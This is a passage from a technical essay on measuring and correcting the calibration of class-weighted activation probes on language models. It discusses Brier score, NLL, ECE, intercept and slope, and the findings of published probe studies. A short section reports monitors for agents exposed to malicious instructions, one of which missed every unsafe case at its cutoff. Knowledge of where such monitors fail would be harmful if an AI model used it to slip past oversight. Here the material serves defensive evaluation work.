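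The refit estimates a whole curve from the test labels, so it partly fits noise. Ferrer and Ramos warn that the minimum it reaches is unlikely to be achievable on other data. With 86 days and this frequency of rain, random forecasts, all with different values, would have an average discrimination part of about 0.012. With 1,000 cases and a prevalence of 2%, the average is 0.00013, a seventh of the true value in the running example. A builder with few positives should therefore compare the probe's discrimination part with that of shuffled copies of its scores before trusting a small value.

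### Small values and their baselines

When positives are rare, even a forecast that ignores the input can get a Brier score close to 0. The best constant forecast is the prevalence π, and its Brier score is π(1−π). At a prevalence of 2%, this baseline is 0.0196, and predicting 0 for every input scores 0.02, so a probe that scores 0.0187 is only slightly better than either. If one case in a thousand is positive, the baseline is 0.000999, and a probe that scores 0.001 is slightly worse than the baseline.

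The baseline for NLL is −π log π − (1−π) log(1−π). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with almost the same title as the one by Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports baselines of 0.211 for the Brier score and 0.614 for NLL on one set of solar flare forecasts. The baselines differ even though the flares and their frequency are the same, so raw Brier scores shouldn't be compared with raw NLL values.

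Dividing by the baseline makes the values easier to read. Ferrer and Ramos recommend this, and they suggest that a system scoring above 1 be either replaced with the constant baseline or recalibrated. The raw weighted scores have a normalized Brier score of 8.5 and a normalized NLL of 5.5. After the correction, these fall to 0.95 and 0.87.

The corrected probe's Brier score is 5% below the baseline, while its NLL is 13% below. The reductions differ because the two measures weight decision thresholds differently. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of t and a miss a loss of 1−t, so the best policy is to flag cases with a probability above t. Both measures add up the losses from the resulting decisions over all values of t between 0 and 1. The Brier score gives every t the same weight, while NLL gives t a weight of 1/(t(1−t)), which is 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%. NLL is therefore more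 sensitive for decisions about rare events, which usually involve thresholds far below 50%.

### Saturated scores

A single case can add at most 1 to the sum in the Brier score, but it can add any amount to the sum in NLL. If a negative case has a score of exactly 1, NLL is infinite, however good the other scores are.

Large class weights make an infinite NLL more likely, because they push logits upwards and scores start to round to 1. Software often avoids the infinity by replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number. If the replacement is 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, one negative case with a score that rounded to 1 adds 34.5 to the sum, which raises NLL by 0.0035 when there are 10,000 cases. That is about a quarter of the running example's discrimination part. A different replacement value would give a different NLL for the same probe. The same mistake raises the Brier score by at most 0.0001.

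A weighted score of 1 does not express certainty, so it does not warrant the heavy penalty that a wrong forecast of 100% would. Whether a score rounds to 1 also depends on the number format. Computing NLL from stored logits removes the rounding. If NLL is still much worse than the Brier score would suggest, the builder should look for a few extreme mistakes before concluding that the scores are poor overall.

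### Scoring only the positives

When positives are rare, they contribute little to the average, so some researchers compute the Brier score for positives alone. This is B₁ from the formula above, the mean of (1−s)² over the positives. In the running example, B₁ is 0.212 for the raw weighted scores, 0.877 for the true probabilities and 0.960 for the constant. Lower is better, so B₁ makes the raw weighted scores look about four times as good as the true probabilities.

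A low B₁ only means that positives have scores near 1, so giving every case a score of 1 would bring it to 0. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that a 2014 study by Wallace and Dahabreh was wrong to conclude from lower Brier scores among positives that undersampling improves probability estimates for the rarer class.

Averaging the positive-class and negative-class Brier scores doesn't help, because the average equals the Brier score on a balanced test set (π = 0.5). The raw weighted scores get a better average (0.189) than the true probabilities (0.439).

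### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows where the scores are wrong and in which direction, which a single number can't. It plots the observed frequency of the event against the score, so calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. In the running example, the raw weighted scores give two points far below the diagonal, one at a score of 0.858 and a frequency of 0.11, and the other at 0.331 and 0.01. If weighting has only shifted the logits by log w and the scores cover a wide range, the curve stays close to the bottom of the plot and rises steeply near a score of 1. On logit axes it becomes a straight line parallel to the diagonal, which is much easier to recognise.

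The usual way to draw a reliability diagram is to bin the scores and plot one point per bin. For one of the rain forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues tried 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins and got three very different diagrams. They recommend plotting the PAV refit instead. Its flat stretches serve as bins, and the data determine where they begin and end. For the European ensemble, one flat stretch covers forecasts from 17% to 38%, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. Another covers forecasts from 40% to 81%, and it rained on 48.1% of those days.

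They also add bands that show how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if the scores were calibrated. To make the bands, they draw a random label for each case, using its score as the probability of a positive label, then refit the curve, and repeat this many times. This method treats the cases as independent, which they may not be when a probe is tested on many prompts from the same conversation.

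### What ECE can hide

ECE is the average vertical distance between a binned reliability diagram and the diagonal. For raw weighted scores, it contains very little information. When every bin's average score is too high, ECE equals the overall average score minus the prevalence, regardless of the choice of bins. In the running example, this is 0.384 − 0.02 = 0.364.

When the scores are roughly right, the ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Suppose a faulty probe gives group A a score of 0.01 and group B a score of 0.0211. It ranks the groups in the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0.27. With ten bins of equal width, all 10,000 cases fall into the first bin, and the ECE is 0 because the average score and the observed frequency are both 0.02. Putting the two groups into separate bins raises the ECE only to 0.02. The Brier score does reflect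 the fault, since it is 0.0198, slightly worse than the 0.0196 for a constant score of 0.02.

Low prevalence makes this problem common, because good probabilities for a rare event are nearly all small and fall into the first bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases spread them out better. But any fixed number of bins hides the variation within each bin, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the resulting error generally remains however large the test set is. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the frequencies noisier. In theory the best number of equal-count bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, but in their simulations the PAV refit was more accurate than every binning they tried.

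Noise also makes ECE too high on average, because the absolute value counts chance deviations in either direction as positive gaps. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe has 20 test cases in each of ten bins, with scores at the bins' midpoints. Its expected ECE is about 0.07. With 2,000 cases per bin, it is about 0.007. An ECE of 0.05 on 200 cases is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, and ECEs from test sets of very different sizes aren't comparable.

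Near-constant scores, by contrast, look too good when measured by ECE. Always predicting 2% gives an ECE of 0, and even always predicting 0 gives an ECE of only 0.02. Choosing a probe by ECE therefore favours probes that barely distinguish between cases. This is one reason Ferrer and Ramos say calibration metrics should not be used to judge how good a system's probabilities are, but only to decide during development whether the system needs recalibrating.

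Some researchers compute ECE from the probe's confidence instead of its score s. With two classes, the confidence is s when s is above 0.5 and 1−s otherwise, and they compare it with the accuracy of the predicted label. This puts cases scored 0.1 and 0.9 in the same bin, which can hide the error that class weighting causes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and a probe splits the cases into a group of 180 with 90 positives and a group of 820 with 10. With balanced weighting (w = 9), the first group scores 0.9 and the second 0.1, so confidence in the predicted class is 0.9 for every case. A cut at 0.5 labels 90 positives and 810 negatives correctly, which is 90% accuracy. Accuracy equals confidence, so the confidence-based ECE is 0. But only half of the cases scored 0.9 are positive, and ECE computed from the scores is 0.144.

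The agreement holds at any prevalence because this probe labels 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives correctly, so its accuracy is always 90%. If only one case in a thousand were positive, the confidence-based ECE would still be 0, although fewer than 1% of the cases scored 0.9 would be positive. A paper that reports a low ECE for a weighted probe should therefore state which kind of ECE it is.

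### Calibration intercept and slope

Neither ECE nor the Brier score can tell a shift from an excessive spread. The calibration intercept and slope can, and both come from small logistic regressions on labelled test data. For the intercept, the builder fits

logit P(y = 1) = a + logit s

with a as the only free number. For the slope, the builder fits

logit P(y = 1) = a′ + b × logit s

and reads off b. Calibrated scores have a = 0 and b = 1. A weighting shift makes a negative, and overfitting pushes b below 1.

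Suppose a second probe in the running example has overfitted, so its logits for groups A and B are twice as far apart as they should be. Without class weights, its average score is still right. The table shows both probes with and without balanced weighting.

| Probe | Score in A | Score in B | Intercept | Slope | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted, unweighted | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.0187 | 0 |
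| Well fitted, weighted | 0.858 | 0.331 | −3.89 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.364 |
| Overfitted, unweighted | 0.186 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0193 | 0.015 |
| Overfitted, weighted | 0.918 | 0.070 | −3.89 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.135 |

Among the weighted probes, the overfitted one has a much better Brier score and ECE because its additional fault happens to lower the score of the large group B, which partly offsets the shift. Subtracting log 49 from both probes' logits reverses the order. The intercept and slope show what is wrong with each probe and how to correct it. A probe with a slope of 1 needs only a constant subtracted from its logits, while a probe with a slope of 0.5 also needs its logits compressed.

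The intercept has to come from the first regression, where the slope is fixed at 1. The constant a′ in the second regression is −3.30 for the overfitted weighted probe and −1.35 for the overfitted unweighted one, so neither matches the shift that weighting caused.

If prevalence differs between the training and test sets, the intercept changes too. When the classes are otherwise the same, its expected value is −log w plus the logit of the test prevalence minus the logit of the training prevalence. For balanced weighting this simplifies to the logit of the test prevalence, which is 0 on a balanced test set. A clearly different value means either that the fitted probe didn't follow the formula, perhaps because it separated its training classes, or that the test cases differ from the training cases in some other way.

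Estimating the intercept doesn't take many labels. In the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 140 of the 674 tumours in the test set were malignant, and the 95% intervals extended about 0.2 on either side of the intercepts. With 20 positives among 1,000 cases from the running example, the interval would extend about 0.45 on either side, which is narrow enough to detect a shift of 3.89.

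The slope is harder to estimate. With the same 20 positives, its interval would extend about 0.36 on either side, so a measured slope of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. In the tumour data, the slopes for the two kinds of regression were 0.99 and 1.03 without resampling, and 0.85 and 0.93 after undersampling. The tumour study attributes slopes below 1 entirely to overfitting, but only because its test cases came from the same population as the training cases. In a new population, a low slope can also mean that the probe separates the classes less well there.

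Scores can be wrong even when their calibration intercept is 0 and their calibration slope is 1. Any logistic regression trained without class weights or a penalty has these values on its own training data, even if the true curve has a different shape. In the earlier example with three activation values, the unweighted probe gave the middle group a score of 2.1% when the true probability was 1%. This error would appear in a reliability diagram but not in the intercept or slope.

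### The case for reporting none of them

Gulati and Wunder do not report a calibration measure because class balancing changed their probes' scores and they added no calibration step afterwards. Their study did not need such a measure, since choosing which answers to review under a fixed budget depends only on the order of the scores. In an appendix, they argue that anyone who needs probabilities should add a calibration step and validate it separately.

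In their own data, 49.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's test answers on MATH were wrong. Balanced scores are calibrated for an error rate of 50%, so the scores would need almost no shift. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, 6.1% were wrong, and the scores would need a shift of about 2.7 on the logit scale. If the probes followed the formula, the Llama probe would have had a much better ECE than the Gemma probe. This difference would only have reflected how often each model made mistakes, but readers would probably have taken it for a difference in quality.

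The objection is convincing for raw ECE, Brier and NLL values, which for a weighted probe mostly measure the class weight and the prevalence. It doesn't apply to the Brier score or NLL after a monotone refit, because these values depend only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does. Reporting them doesn't require treating the raw scores as probabilities.

Reporting the intercept and slope also helps people who reuse a published probe, because a score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability and they may not read the appendix. From an intercept of −3.89, they can see that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and estimate the correction. They can also compare the intercept with the value expected from w to check whether the simple correction would work. Measuring the intercept and slope requires no new data if the builder already has labelled test cases with a realistic prevalence.

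A study that only ranks cases can therefore reasonably omit these measures if it reports w and the class counts. If others might use the scores as probabilities, it is better to report the measures both before and after recalibration, on cases not used to recalibrate. In the running example, recalibration would lower the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.0187, against a baseline of 0.0196, and move the intercept from −3.89 to 0. The values before recalibration should carry a label such as "raw scores, not probabilities", so that nobody uses them to compare probes. Readers should judge the probe's forecasts by the values after recalibration.

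| Diagnostic | What it detects | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, compared with π(1−π) | Overall quality of forecasts in the test population | Raw weighted scores do badly even if they rank well; without the baseline, values for rare events look excellent |
| NLL, compared with its baseline | The same, with more emphasis on thresholds near 0 and 1 | A few saturated mistakes can dominate it |
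| Brier score or NLL after a monotone refit | How well the order separates the classes | The refit fits noise in small test sets; values depend on prevalence |
| Brier score for positives only | How close the positives' scores are to 1 | It improves whenever all scores go up |
| Reliability diagram | Where the scores are wrong, and in which direction | Its shape can depend on the bins; sparse regions are noisy |
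| ECE | The average gap between scores and frequencies | It is 0 for a constant equal to the prevalence, depends on the bins and is too high in small samples; the confidence version can miss a weighting shift |
| Calibration intercept | Scores that are too high or too low overall, as after weighting | It also changes with the test prevalence, and can be 0 when the spread is wrong |
| Calibration slope | Logits that are too spread out, as after overfitting | It is noisy with few positives and can miss a curve of the wrong shape |

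## How well calibrated are published probes?

Some published probes, including some trained with class weights, are well calibrated on new cases that resemble their training data. Calibration usually gets much worse when the share of positives changes, with or without class weights. In the study that looks most like a counterexample to the log w shift, the weights were so mild that the formula predicts only a small error.

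### A weighted probe with a low ECE

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, call their probes "highly calibrated" and report an ECE below 0.1, although they trained with weighted cross-entropy. They studied reasoning models, which often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. They split each chain of reasoning into chunks that contain one answer each and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each answer right or wrong. The probes read the activation at the last token of each chunk and predict whether its answer is right. The study covers six models and four problem sets: GSM8K, MATH, AIME (a harder mathematics competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions).

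Zhang and colleagues weight each correct answer in the loss by wα, where w is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data and α is chosen by a search over values between 0.3 and 3. This should shift the logit by log(wα), rather than by log w as balanced weighting would. They report the share of correct answers in the training data for five of the six models, which is enough to calculate the expected shift for 20 probes. Its size ranges from 0.05 to 1.0, with a median of 0.3, compared with 3.89 in the running example, where w = 49.

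The table shows the four probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the test prevalence π. This score is π(1−π), with π calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Problems | Correct in training | α | log(wα) | ECE | Brier | Constant's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
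| GSM8K | 71% | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 77% | 2.0 | −0.51 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| AIME | 35% | 0.3 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 0.7 | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The shifts are small partly because neither class is rare. Between 21% and 84% of the training answers are correct, so w stays between 0.18 and 3.9.

The other reason is that α cancels much of w. Zhang and colleagues ranked candidate probes by validation accuracy and chose the smallest of the top ten. With the usual cut at 0.5, accuracy is highest when a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, which requires wα = 1. Selecting for accuracy therefore tends to undo the weighting. The chosen α brought the total weight, wα, closer to 1 for 16 of the 20 probes and further from 1 for two. α could not always cancel w completely, because a training set with 84% correct answers would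 need an α of about 5.4, well outside the search range.

A small shift δ changes a score s by about δ·s(1−s). For a calibrated probe, the average of s(1−s) equals the expected Brier score, so the shift alone should produce an ECE of about |δ| times the Brier score. This rough estimate is 0.07 for the MATH probe in the table and below 0.1 for 19 of the 20 probes. An ECE below 0.1 is therefore expected at these weights and is little evidence about the calibration of a probe trained with w = 49.

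The results are also less uniform than the claim suggests. Of the 24 ECE values in the main table, three are 0.13 or 0.14 and another three are 0.10. Zhang and colleagues also say every probe has an AUROC above 0.7, but the KnowLogic probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B has an AUROC of 0.67.

The probe in the AIME row has an AUROC of 0.80, but its Brier score is no better than the constant's, which is why the constant's score is worth checking. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on the 2025 competition, where only about 12% of the model's intermediate answers were correct. If nothing else had changed, the fall from 35% in training to 12% would have lowered the true logits by 1.4. The class weight lowered the scores by only 0.6, which leaves them 0.8 too high.

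The probe for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model was less well calibrated than the one for the reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may strengthen the information about correctness. But the ordinary model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259 chunks. The smaller training set could explain some or all of the difference.

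Zhang and colleagues also stopped the reasoning model as soon as the score for an intermediate answer passed 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They justify this use of the scores by saying that the scores are calibrated. However, they obtained the result by trying a range of thresholds, and any increasing transformation of the scores would have given the same set of stopping points.

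The tool-calling probe from *PRISM* is a better example of what heavy weighting does. It was 93.83% accurate, while always guessing the common class was 99.92% accurate. Only 0.08% of the examples belong to the rare class, so nearly all of the probe's errors are false alarms, and at most 1.3% of the examples it assigns to the rare class can belong there. With the rare class at 0.08%, balanced weighting would mean a w of about 1,250 and a shift of 7.1, seven times the largest shift in Zhang and colleagues' study.

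### When the share of correct answers changes

Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on problem sets not used to train them. Their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller reasoning model, are close to a natural experiment on the effect of prevalence. The probe in the next table was trained on KnowLogic, where 21% of this model's answers were correct.

| Test problems | Correct in test (approximate) | AUROC | ECE |
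|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15% | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| MATH | 56% | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | 63% | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The probe ranks answers about equally well on all three sets. Its ECE is low only on AIME, where the share of correct answers is close to the share in training. Class weighting can't explain the difference, because the shift it causes for this probe is only 0.15 and is the same in every row.

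The KnowLogic probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B also ranked AIME answers well but was poorly calibrated on them. Its AUROC was 0.81 and its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.80 and 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME itself. The difference in AUROC could easily be due to chance, because the test set has only about 38 correct answers from 30 problems. About 44% of the KnowLogic training answers were correct, compared with 12% of the AIME test answers. If the logits in each class are normally distributed and only the prevalence of correct answers changed, the expected ECE is about 0.2, so the change in prevalence accounts for much of the error but probably not all of it.

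For the probe trained on GSM8K, the same calculation overestimates the calibration error instead. The share of correct answers fell from 71% to 12%, which should produce an ECE of nearly 0.6, but the actual value was 0.25. The probe's scores must also have fallen on the harder problems, though not far enough to match the drop in accuracy. Correcting this probe for prevalence alone would therefore overcorrect it.

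Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues found similar failures in probes trained without class weights (*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, 2026). Their probes read the activation at the end of a prompt and predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will solve the problem. They translated 3,000 MATH problems from English into nine other languages and sampled five answers per problem from each of eight model configurations. They trained the probes to predict the fraction of the five answers that were correct, using ordinary squared error with a penalty on large coefficients, and chose the layer and the penalty by Brier score, which rewards calibration.

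Probes trained and tested in the same language had a mean ECE of 0.032 over the eight configurations. Each test set had 450 problems. With that many cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.05 by chance, depending on how strongly the five answers to one problem agree. So these probes show no clear sign of miscalibration.

The next table compares them with probes trained only on English and with "pooled" probes trained on all ten languages. Each probe had 2,100 training prompts. The values are averages over the eight configurations and the nine other languages.

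| Training data | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| Ten languages pooled | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| Same language as the test | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

The English probes kept most of their ability to rank, but their ECE was three times that of the same-language probes. Pooled training lowered the ECE for every configuration, by 38% to 69%. One likely reason for the English probes' errors is that success rates vary between languages. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the English test problems but only 14.5% of the Swahili ones.

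Paganelli and colleagues conclude that rankings transfer more reliably than probability scales. This is right on average, but rankings did not always transfer well. For the model gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort, the English probe had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.690 for the same-language probes, so it kept only about half of their advantage over chance.

A probe can rank answers better than chance and still have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast. For Qwen3-0.6B, the English probe had an AUROC of 0.710 in the other languages, but its Brier score was 0.120, worse than the 0.112 from always forecasting each language's own success rate. The English probe for gpt-oss-20b with high effort also did worse than the constant forecast (0.125 against 0.120), while the pooled probes beat it for all eight configurations. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses each language's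 success rate on the test problems, but a few labelled answers per language would give a reasonable estimate of that rate.

One correction for all languages did not solve the problem. Paganelli and colleagues fitted an increasing map from scores to probabilities on validation data from all ten languages. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the English probe's ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099, while pooled training gave 0.043. The correction raised the ECE from 0.133 to 0.141 for one of their other probes, which predicted Qwen3.5-4B's success from Qwen3-4B's activations. The same score corresponds to different success rates in different languages, so no single map can be right for all of them.

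### Overconfidence without class weights

Sarfati and colleagues also used unweighted cross-entropy. Their main probe estimates whether a forecast by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict news events, will turn out to be correct. The probe and the confidence written in the model's own answer ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts with a written confidence of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time.

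The figure of 0.044 may be slightly too low. Sarfati and colleagues tried 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven reading positions, and they chose the probe using results from the same test questions. The probe kept its advantage over stated confidence on two other question sets, but its calibration was worse there, with an ECE of 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage.

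They attribute the good calibration to the loss, which pushes scores towards the observed frequency of correct answers. But their attention probes, which take a learned weighted average over the tokens, used the same loss and were persistently overconfident. The covariance probe they settled on, which uses how activation coordinates vary together across the tokens, ranked forecasts equally well and was much better calibrated. For another model, GLM-4.5-Air, their main probe was an attention probe trained on about 12,000 examples, and its ECE was 0.102. So a strictly proper loss does not guarantee calibration, even with that many training examples.

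Their mathematics experiment shows that a probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. They trained probes on MATH problems and tested them on competition problems, using two versions of Qwen3-8B. One version had extra training in stating its confidence. Its probe had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.929, but an ECE of 0.143. After recalibration, the same model's stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.125) but ranked answers less well. This comparison is fairer than the one for forecasts, where the probe learned from tens of thousands of labelled answers and they did not recalibrate the stated confidence.

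Overfitting is another possible cause of bad calibration. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* describes its raw probe scores as severely miscalibrated. The probes are penalised logistic regressions trained on 800 statements, one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 400 medical questions. The classes are therefore equal in size, and balanced weighting would have no effect. But with so few statements and thousands of coordinates, the probes can almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly, which makes overconfident scores likely.

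The study tests whether recalibration helps, using two standard methods, four language models and four writing styles. It fitted each recalibration map on about 100 statements and measured the ECE on about 100 others. That is a very small sample for the study's own standard, which treats an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration. With 100 scores spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe has an expected ECE of about 0.1. The test can detect severe overconfidence in the raw scores, but it can't confirm that the recalibrated scores meet the 0.05 standard.

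Extreme scores can also come from the form of the probe. Paganelli and colleagues used linear regression, which can give values below 0 or above 1, and replaced these with exactly 0 or 1. Their probe for gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, trained on Qwen3-4B's activations in English, had an NLL of 2.11 in the other languages. Recalibration lowered the NLL to 0.58 and left the AUROC at 0.584. A few wrong predictions of exactly 0 or 1 would be enough to produce an NLL as high as 2.11.

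### Underestimates on balanced test sets

The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* err in the opposite direction. Their calibration curves lie mostly above the diagonal, so the researchers conclude that the probes consistently underestimate the stakes. Class weighting is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers generated their training prompts in high-stakes and low-stakes pairs. Even after they filtered out unclear examples, balanced weights would probably have been close to 1.

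This underestimation may not carry over to deployment, because the researchers also balanced every test set to be half high-stakes. If 70% of the test conversations scored around 0.5 are high-stakes, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 5% would by itself reduce that share to 11%, and a score of 0.5 would then be a large overestimate.

GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers removed those it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Real traffic includes such conversations, so the calibration curves could be shaped differently in deployment even if the prevalence were the same.

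Calibration also varied between the six test sets. It was particularly poor on a set of mental health posts, where the probes also ranked cases badly, and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test cases. The researchers attribute the poor calibration on the medical dialogues to the small number of cases in each bin. To allow for imperfect calibration when they combined the probe with a classifier that needs more compute, they sent that classifier the conversations with scores closest to the median rather than 0.5, so the choice depended only on the ranking.

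### Calibrated scores that miss most wrong answers

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that was well calibrated without correction. It reads the activations of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters while they solve hard mathematics problems, and estimates whether the final answer will be correct. Subhnil and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy at every step of the solution. A version trained with the Brier score as its loss had similar calibration and AUROC.

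The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Although the probe was well calibrated, the activations therefore improved AUROC by only about 0.03 and 0.04. This was more than chance would explain, but less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest improvement they would count.

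They then looked at which wrong answers the probe missed, meaning those it scored at 0.5 or above. They sorted the wrong solutions into two kinds by restarting the model from many points in each one and counting how often it reached the right answer. In the first kind, a single step made success very unlikely from then on. In the second, the model could still recover at every point they tested. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the first kind and 47% of the second.

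A probe can have these high miss rates and still be well calibrated. Most solutions in the data were correct, so a probe that always predicted the overall share of correct solutions would be perfectly calibrated but miss every wrong one. The miss rates also do not show that the probe is miscalibrated for these two groups, because the groups contain only wrong answers, and calibration is measured over all cases with a given score.

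The difference between 81% and 47% partly reflects the ranking, because the probe tends to give higher scores to solutions ruined by a single step. If we draw one solution of each kind at random from the larger model's mistakes, the ruined one scores higher 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, using the success rates from the restarts as targets for the incorrect solutions. This probe gave the ruined solution the higher score only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the targets may not be the only reason for the reversal. But the activations support either order, and we couldn't have told from the first probe's good calibration which one it had learned.

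## When is a probability needed, and how can a score be turned into one?

The raw score of a weighted probe is enough for decisions that depend only on order, such as which prompts to review first. A builder needs probabilities to weigh consequences, add up risks, combine different probes or tell a person how likely something is. The simplest way to get them is to subtract log w from the logit. This needs no labels, but it assumes that weighting shifted the logit by log w and that the deployment population resembles the training population. If either assumption is in doubt, the builder needs labelled cases, especially positives.

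### Decisions that use only the order

A team that reviews the top 1% of prompts gets the same queue from the raw scores as from perfectly calibrated probabilities. A cutoff chosen to limit false alarms doesn't need probabilities either. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to find errors in a language model's reasoning, sets one cutoff at the 99th percentile of the scores of error-free samples. About 1% of error-free samples should score above it, whatever scale the scores are on.

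Such a cutoff requires only negatives, but it can require many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number. Suppose the builder puts the cutoff at the highest score among m independent negatives. The chance that more than a share α of all negatives score above it is at most (1−α)^m. To bring this bound below 5%, the builder needs at least 59 negatives for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1%, and 2,995 for α = 0.1%.

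The negatives also have to be the units for which false alarms matter in practice. Gao tested monitors on language-model agents that had read malicious instructions, and treated ten attempts at one task as a single case. If each harmless attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of the ten-attempt cases will have at least one. Gao therefore set the cutoffs on whole cases. Even so, cutoffs meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao describes as a mismatch between the calibration and test data.

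At the 5% setting, one of the monitors caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, even though its AUROC was 0.922. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the result insufficiently supported. Still, recalibrating the scores would not have helped, because the same cases would have stayed below the cutoff.

A system with two cutoffs can also work using only the order of the scores. Kramár and colleagues trust their probe when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

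### Decisions that need a probability

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A case is worth flagging when its probability is above 1/21, or 4.8%. For a probe trained with w = 49, the matching cutoff on the raw score is 49/(49+20) = 0.71.

In the running example, group A (score 0.858, true probability 11%) is above the threshold and group B (0.331, 1%) is below it. The table measures harm in units of one false alarm.

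| Policy | False alarms | Missed positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag scores above 0.71 (group A) | 890 | 90 | 2,690 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Flag scores above 0.048 (everybody) | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |

The last row shows what happens if the builder works out the right probability threshold but applies it to the raw score. This costs more than twice as much as having no probe.

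A builder with labelled cases from deployment could avoid probabilities here by trying every cutoff and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. But that cutoff is chosen for one fixed set of harms. If the harm from a miss varies from case to case, as with Elkan's credit card transactions, each case needs its own threshold, and probabilities let the builder set them all without a separate search for each.

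Adding up risks also requires probabilities. After reviewing group A, a manager may want to know how many positives remain among the 9,000 unreviewed cases. The true probabilities add up to 90, while the raw scores add up to about 2,980. Comparing raw scores from probes trained with different class weights causes the reversals described earlier. Converting each probe's scores to probabilities removes these reversals if the conversions are accurate.

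### Should a person see a probability or a rank?

A rank may be more useful than a probability when the output goes to a person. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, built a detector for a rare pattern in heart tracings that can indicate a dangerous rhythm disorder. Only 142 of 66,951 recordings had the pattern. The detector reports a percentile, which shows where a recording's score falls within a fixed set of reference scores.

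Altman's first reason is that probabilities for such a rare condition are small even when a tracing is suspicious, so a doctor may dismiss a case that deserves a second look. The second is that probabilities depend on how common the condition is, which differs between hospitals. Raw scores can also vary between sites. One detector's 99th-percentile raw score was 0.0336 in a German collection and 0.0125 in a Chinese one, a factor of 2.7.

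To make the percentiles useful, Altman groups them into named levels and reports how many recordings a doctor would have to review at each.

| Level | Flagged per 1,000 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or above | 99.9 | 93% | 2% |
| Moderate or above | 5.8 | 81% | 30% |
| High or above | 2.0 | 70% | 76% |
| Very high | 1.0 | 44% | 91% |

This is a good way to present a screening tool because it shows both the workload and the yield. But the precision column depends on prevalence, just as a probability does. Altman ran the detector on 10,344 recordings from a third collection, only two of which had the label. Nine recordings reached the High level or above, and none of them had the pattern, compared with about three quarters of such recordings in the original data. Altman therefore says that each site has to measure precision and recall again.

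Percentiles are also easy to misread. Recordings in the Low level score higher than about 90% of the reference set, but according to the table, only about 0.3% of the recordings in that level have the pattern. A doctor who sees "90th percentile" could easily assume a much higher risk. If the site has enough labels to estimate the probability, showing it next to the average risk would address Altman's worry about small numbers.

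### Subtracting log w

The usual recalibration methods differ mainly in how much they estimate from labelled data. Most of them change the probe's logit z in a straight line:

logit p = A + B × z.

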